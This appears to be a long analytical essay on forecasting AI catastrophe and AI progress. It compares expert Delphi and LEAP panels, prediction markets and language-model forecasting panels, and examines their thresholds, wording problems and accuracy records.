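These percentages are hard to interpret because a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", or a worldwide loss of privacy. Two experts who both say 20% may be thinking of different events, one of a pandemic and the other of online fraud. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion, where "severe" ends, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" begins.

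Small harms can also add up to a catastrophe on this scale. One expert wrote that it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of biased AI decisions under $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Cybercrime could also reach the Delphi's threshold. LEAP's experts expect the yearly cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI to grow from $25 billion in 2026 to $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progresses slowly. If losses rise steadily between the years they forecast, the total for 2026 to 2030 is about $170 billion, and AI would need to play a part in only 60% of that to reach $100 billion.

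The count of 18 risks is uncertain. False information was one of the 18, at 12.8%, but the 95% interval for that average runs from 8.9% to 18.1%. The count also doesn't show how likely it is that at least one catastrophe happens. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If the same few disasters lay behind all of them, it could be close to the highest single figure, 21.5%. The organisers didn't ask for this joint probability, and they warn against reading the results as evidence that it is high.

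Between rounds, experts saw charts of the panel's answers and other people's comments, with summaries written by AI. The examples in the supplement show this feedback for the harm estimates only in round three, so experts may have had just one chance to revise those estimates after seeing it. The questionnaire also came with each person's earlier answers filled in, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

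The paper gives final estimates but doesn't report how far they had moved since the first round. That omission matters because the first-round averages show what the panel thought independently, before feedback. The data are public, so anyone could compare the first and final estimates of the 214 people who finished. The comparison would show whether feedback raised the estimates or just brought them closer together. It wouldn't show whether feedback made them more accurate, and Delphi's fairly good record in experiments comes from questions with answers that could be checked.

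### Comparing the Delphi with LEAP

LEAP's organisers began with lists of the people officials would be most likely to consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies, and policy researchers. Few of them joined. Murphy and colleagues report that 57 of the 1,640 people listed from industry took part, as did 96 of the 881 from policy. They reweighted the answers so that the panel resembled the original lists in ways they could observe, which left the main results unchanged. But they couldn't observe the level of worry among people who never replied, so the panel may still be more or less worried than the people on the lists. Unlike the Delphi, LEAP pays its members partly for accuracy.

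The LEAP experts' median of 62% for an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 comes from the ninth survey, in May and June 2026. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The one-in-four chance by 2031 that the Forecasting Research Institute reports applies only if the event happens at all, so the unconditional chance is roughly 62% × 25%, or 16%. (Medians don't multiply exactly, so this is an approximation.)

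The table compares that figure with three others that have similar deadlines. The Manifold price is an older snapshot from *Probability of AI-caused disaster*.

| Forecast | What counts | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, median | One AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2031 | about 16% |
| Delphi, mean for dangerous capabilities | 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable social and political harm | September 2030 | 21.5% |
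| Manifold traders | 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage due to AI | End of 2029 | 32% |
| LEAP experts, median | An AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid |

The size of the harm has by far the largest effect on the experts' estimates. For 2050, LEAP's experts gave the smaller event a 62% chance and the death of a tenth of humanity a 1% to 5% chance, depending on how fast AI progresses. The first estimate is 12 to 62 times the second, even though the same people gave both in the same survey, without discussion.

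Smaller changes in the threshold matter too. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* showed an 80% probability of a malfunction that causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) showed 40% for a version that requires 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, though the two figures may be from different dates.

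The Delphi's estimate of 21.5% is higher than LEAP's 16%, even though the Delphi required 20,000 times as many deaths and both panels used the same $100 billion threshold. Almost any single disaster that met the Delphi's standard for deaths or money would also meet LEAP's, so the difference in thresholds should have made the Delphi's estimate lower. Part of the reason it was higher must be that the Delphi counted harms LEAP didn't, such as the collapse of democracy or years of accumulated fraud.

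Panel selection probably contributes too. The Delphi panel consisted of AI risk specialists rating their own specialities, while LEAP's panel includes economists and engineers who may never have worked on catastrophic risks.

The two studies also differed in how they summarized forecasts, since the Delphi published means and LEAP published medians. If three quarters of a panel say 5% and the rest say 70%, the mean is 21% and the median is 5%. The choice between mean and median matters most when experts disagree sharply, as the Delphi's did about how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes.

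Any of these differences could explain the whole gap, so comparing the two panels gives almost no evidence about whether the Delphi's feedback raised its estimates. Manifold's 32% suggests that feedback isn't needed to produce a high estimate. To measure the feedback's effect, organisers would have to give it to a random half of one panel and ask everyone the same question.

Delphi organisers would need a comparison group that doesn't confer, because people also change their minds on their own. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 LEAP members answered the same question twice, nine months apart. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A Delphi with rounds nine months apart might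 well have recorded the same rise, and its organisers could easily have attributed it to the feedback.

### A probability or a share of the vote

LEAP's forecast for rapid AI progress by 2030 caused a dispute about wording. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and wrote in the first version of their paper that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23% chance. But they had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was.

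These can be very different numbers. Suppose Ana thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to vote for the rapid scenario. If it doesn't, she still expects 15% to vote for it, because she thinks some colleagues will overrate the progress they see. Her best forecast of the vote share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate could also forecast 22.5% if they expect a split vote.

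Critics raised the problem in comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), and the institute corrected its paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But the correction can't establish how people understood the question when they answered it. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread it, and others may have unknowingly given the probability of the scenario itself, so the 23% mixes answers to at least two questions.

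The institute sensibly asked about a vote because nobody can objectively measure in 2030 which of three long descriptions came closest. Without a vote, it couldn't score the forecasts or pay for accuracy. A question in a later LEAP survey also relied on a vote, but was better because the answer is clearly a probability. Experts estimated how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%, and gave 2050 as the median year if it happens.

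The largest known effect of wording on AI forecasts comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023. They asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close, but the median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Asking the public for odds instead of percentages had a similarly large effect on their estimates of extinction risk.

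A carefully defined forecasting question can still exclude events that people care about. In LEAP's ninth survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because both models had already been released, so the question didn't resolve in favour of forecasters who had correctly expected heavy government intervention.

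### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Some forecasts about AI can now be scored. In the AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast, about a year ahead, where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The respondents, who had found the survey mainly through X and a newsletter, were a very unusual sample. According to Epoch AI, half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly, for example in human extinction.

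They did well on benchmarks. Apart from the software test SWE-bench Verified, where they were somewhat too high, their median forecasts were these:

| Test | Best score near the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
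| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Some forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend in Cybench scores. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because skill at hacking would invite scrutiny.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26 on the scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Three related decisions by one company are too few to judge the respondents' accuracy, but they are closer to the questions regulators ask than a mathematics score is.

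The survey's largest error was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The organisers contributed to the error by giving respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months old. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same growth rate to that number, they would have forecast about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the error. Averaging the forecasts could not remove this part of the error, because all respondents had been given the same figure.

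On these questions, respondents who expected AI to surpass humans by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later. Respondents overestimated how worried Americans would become about technology. They expected 2% to name it as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

### Biology

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions about AI and biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study, most experts thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but one of OpenAI's models had already done so by April 2025. The 30% forecast for OpenAI's weapons rating was a similar mistake. Many respondents in the AI Digest survey had argued that models wouldn't invent truly new threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but OpenAI's standard also covered meaningful help for people with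 basic training.

In the laboratory trial on virus reconstruction, experts erred in the opposite direction, and their median forecast of novices' success was five times too high. Part of the reason may be that answering questions about laboratory work is much easier to automate than the work itself. A risk modeller who raised all the experts' estimates because they had underestimated AI's test scores would have made the estimate of novices' success even less accurate.

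### Mathematics and the pace of progress

LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them said more than 81%, and another quarter said less than 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's computer-checked solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

The 60% forecast was on the right side of 50%, and it will earn a Brier score of 0.16 if the question resolves "Yes". The panel was much further off on timing. Its forecasts of 10% by the end of 2027 and 20% by 2030 would score 0.81 and 0.64 on a "Yes". But if the Clay Institute has to accept a solution first, its two-year wait means the 2027 question will resolve "No" and the 10% forecast will score an excellent 0.01, even though OpenAI published its solution more than a year before the deadline.

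Other forecasters did no better. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd, a member of LEAP's panel, had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

Todd's comparison covers 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI experts underestimated progress by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Across questions from all fields in the 2022 tournament, however, superforecasters and experts did about equally well, according to *Assessing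 Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

FrontierMath gives the clearest comparison. LEAP's median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, but AI reached 94% in September 2026. Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was higher than most of the panel's, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. The 421 AI Digest respondents, mostly junior enthusiasts, got this right and so beat LEAP's panel of eminent scientists, economists and policy researchers on this benchmark, despite having less information.

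A more recent forecast showed the same pattern. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a result of 3.1 hours.

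Todd's verdict needs some correction because he scored many of these forecasts before they were due. If someone predicts that AI will reach 75% in 2030, we can see that the forecast was too low as soon as AI passes 75%, but we can't know it was too high until 2030. An early check therefore finds more forecasts that were too low than too high. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

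Even so, the benchmark misses are too large and consistent for early scoring to explain. Averaging can't fix them, because most of the panel was wrong in the same direction. Discussion may not fix them either. Participants in the 2022 tournament had months to argue, and the median superforecaster still expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad ten years later than it did. A simple trend line might have helped more. Todd attributes many of his own low forecasts to a guess that the faster progress since 2024 would partly fade.

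An official who thinks LEAP underestimates AI progress might also raise its estimates of catastrophe, but the panel's own answers support an increase of only a few percentage points. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median expert gave 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Increasing the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 75%, with slow progress as the only alternative, raises the combined estimate from 2% to 4%. To justify a figure much above 5%, the official would have to believe that the experts also underestimate the danger of rapid progress, which benchmark scores cannot show.

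## Panels of language models

LEAP surveys its experts monthly, and a three-round Delphi usually takes three to four months. A panel of language models can answer in minutes, and organisers can rerun it whenever the news changes. They use several models, or give one model several roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer. The panelists then go through the usual Delphi rounds, with another model as facilitator. Risk modellers already use simulated experts, which supplied the estimates for eight of the nine attack models in the study that included ransomware.

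### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested panels of five roles, all played by the same model. Most risk parameters have no known value, so they began with numbers they could check: how often AI agents succeed on three collections of hacking tasks. They hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' rates with a description of each agent, and asked for the missing number. They repeated this for every agent. These are the results for panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1:

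| | Correlation with the true rates | Average error (percentage points) | Error from averaging the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

The panels were far more accurate than the simple average, but the BountyBench correlations overstate their accuracy. Agents on that benchmark patched 58% of the flaws and detected only 3%, so a panel could get a high correlation just by predicting that patching is easier than detection. Within one kind of task, the correlation was about 0.71.

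Memory doesn't seem to explain the results. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall the Cybench rates without any other data, the errors were 13 to 19 points. But the panels did need to be told which agents they were judging. With all the names hidden, the correlations were −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. They are probably negative because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, and a panel with no other information will guess near that average.

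Filling a gap in a table is also easier than estimating a new risk. The largest deviation on CyberGym came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Risk modellers need this kind of extrapolation because they mostly ask about AI systems more capable than today's. The ranges that panelists gave with their estimates contained the true value only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

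### Comparison with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies. In the two-hour malware pilot, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. But Group A had three people, and nobody knows whether they or the less worried Group B were right.

In the ransomware study, the panels' probabilities were close to the human medians, but their counts were not. These are the medians after revision for the most capable AI:

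| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attacks per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives roughly 8,400 attacks a year for GPT-5.1 and 158,000 for Opus 4.1, so a risk modeller's choice of model would change the estimate by a factor of about 19. Both panels listed the same obstacles for new criminals, such as police action and a crowded market, so the modeller can't tell from their reasons which number to use.

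The third study was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050, with strong warming, both panels' medians were about half the human experts' 120 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz also reran the GPT-5.1 panel with a few years of newer measurements, which lowered its median for 2300 from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Updating a human study this way would require reconvening the experts. But the new measurements were within a millimetre of the earlier trend, so it is far from obvious that they justify cutting a forecast for 2300 by a fifth, and Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that they do.

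### Whether revision helped

The accuracy tests used only the first round. They support averaging the models' separate estimates, but don't show whether exchanging reasons and revising, as in a Delphi, makes a panel of models more accurate. The comparisons with human panels included a second round, but their questions have no known answers, so they can't show this either.

Revision clearly did harm on one ransomware question. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The question was meant to be about that average loss, but its wording was ambiguous, and four of the five panelists on each model started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. The fifth Opus 4.1 panelist had answered the intended question, with an estimate of $575,000. After the facilitator's summary, it cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side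 for ransom." The fifth GPT-5.1 panelist kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had factored in the chance of payment.

After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the ambiguous question, every panelist's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. The models' reasoning had revealed the ambiguity, so organisers could use a cheap simulated panel to find badly worded questions before paying human experts to answer them.

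Revision also removed most of the disagreement between roles. In the ransomware study, it reduced the average difference between roles on the same model from 2.4 percentage points per task to 0.5, but the difference between models given the same role fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. A reader who saw only one model's narrow final range would miss most of the uncertainty, so organisers should use several models and publish the first-round answers.

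Testing whether revision helps would be easy. All the accuracy tests, including those with hidden names, cost about $350 for the two models. A researcher could add a second round and compare each round's average with the known success rates.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by language models, in September 2026. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each week every model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The description doesn't mention a round in which models see one another's answers, so AIRO appears to average independent forecasts rather than run a Delphi panel.

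At launch, the four models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, chosen for their scores on an index of general AI ability. The dashboard reports their median. The table sets its first forecasts, from Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), beside those of human panels. The event is a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity, though the exact definitions differ slightly:

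| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

AIRO's figures are very close to those of the tournament's AI experts. This may be a coincidence, but the tournament's results are easy to find online and may have been in the models' training data or search results. If they were, the match adds little support to the experts' view.

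The median also hides how far one model's forecast is from the rest. For 2050, the forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Since the median was 6%, the other two must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. The line on the dashboard could therefore move a long way when a new model joins. If the middle two models both said 6%, and a newcomer that agreed with Opus 5 replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would fall to 3.75% even if the danger had not changed. Keeping one older model running alongside the new ones would help to distinguish such jumps from responses to real news.

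### How accurate AI forecasters have become

In ForecastBench's July 2026 results, several AI systems performed about as well as superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into parts, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

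AI forecasters have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and AI systems. On 20 August 2026, they held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system came third in the spring Cup, but describes these results as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

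Metaculus runs a stricter test, in which ten of its best human forecasters, called Pros, answer the same new questions as the bots. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus pools each side's forecasts and compares the probabilities they gave to what happened, on a logarithmic scale where zero is a tie. The last column translates each score into the probability that the bot team would give an outcome if the Pros gave it 50%:

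| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 50% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

Comparisons published up to May 2026 still showed the best humans well ahead of models because the newest results available were almost a year old. Models and the programs that direct their research improved in the meantime. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a result statistically indistinguishable from a tie between humans and models. The best individuals may still have an edge, since four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

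Adding more bots to the team lowered its score. The summer score of −0.26 came from the ten bots with the best records, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Selecting good forecasters matters for machines as it does for people, and taking the median doesn't protect a panel if many of its members are weak.

### Good Judgment's objections

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the claim of parity. The ForecastBench comparison relies on forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update. AI systems are answering different questions two years later, so comparing the two requires a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment also argues that many questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, reward looking things up in databases more than judgment.

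In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster adds that because new systems enter every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. These are good reasons to doubt the ranking at the top of ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time and has announced a new round with superforecasters.

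The objections are much weaker against Metaculus's test, because its Pros forecast the same questions in the same period as the bots, had three days for each question, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. In July, Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead over the bots as evidence for its side. The 2026 results have since overturned that evidence, at least for questions that resolve within months.

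### Copied forecasts and shared errors

Some of the models' accuracy on ForecastBench comes from other forecasters, because the benchmark shows entrants the market price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received. *The copier line* compares ForecastBench's own simple models with and without the price, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. They scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Cassi's system scored about 5.7 points higher than the unchanged price, so the best systems may add some accuracy of their own.

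Prediction markets offer no reliable price on AI catastrophe for a language model to copy. The nearest substitutes are published estimates from human panels, which disagree widely. If a model bases its forecast on these estimates, counting that forecast as another vote gives the panels' opinions extra weight.

Models can also make the same mistake without copying each other. In the ransom question, four of five panelists misread the wording in the same way on both GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, which come from different companies. Lorenz and Fritz measured how far the models' estimates differed, but not how closely their errors were related. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 among three older models. At that correlation, AIRO's four models would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Newer models could be more or less alike than the ones Spiro tested, but all four of AIRO's come from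 two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Models and people can share errors too. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In September, OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Superforecasters have been among those who most underestimated AI progress, so models that match their accuracy are less reassuring on AI than on other subjects.

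### Conditional questions and rare events

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

Conditional forecasts would still mix a law's effect with the circumstances that led a parliament to pass it. A panel of models could try to separate them by estimating the risk with and without the law in each set of circumstances, then averaging the estimates, weighted by how likely each set is. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, too many for human experts to assess but not for models. The accuracy of such estimates is unknown, and averaging wouldn't remove an error repeated across all the combinations.

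The institute has found a way to test such forecasts in *Freeciv*, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which is impossible with a real law. Success in a game would be limited evidence about AI policy, but the test would at least show whether a model can distinguish a cause from a warning sign.

Like human panels, AIRO has too few outcomes to score its forecasts of rare events. Running the models every week produces more forecasts, such as the 0.01% for an AI catastrophe within 12 months, but no more outcomes. Even if Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate on every question that resolves this year, that would not show which has the more accurate forecast for 2050, where they differ fivefold.
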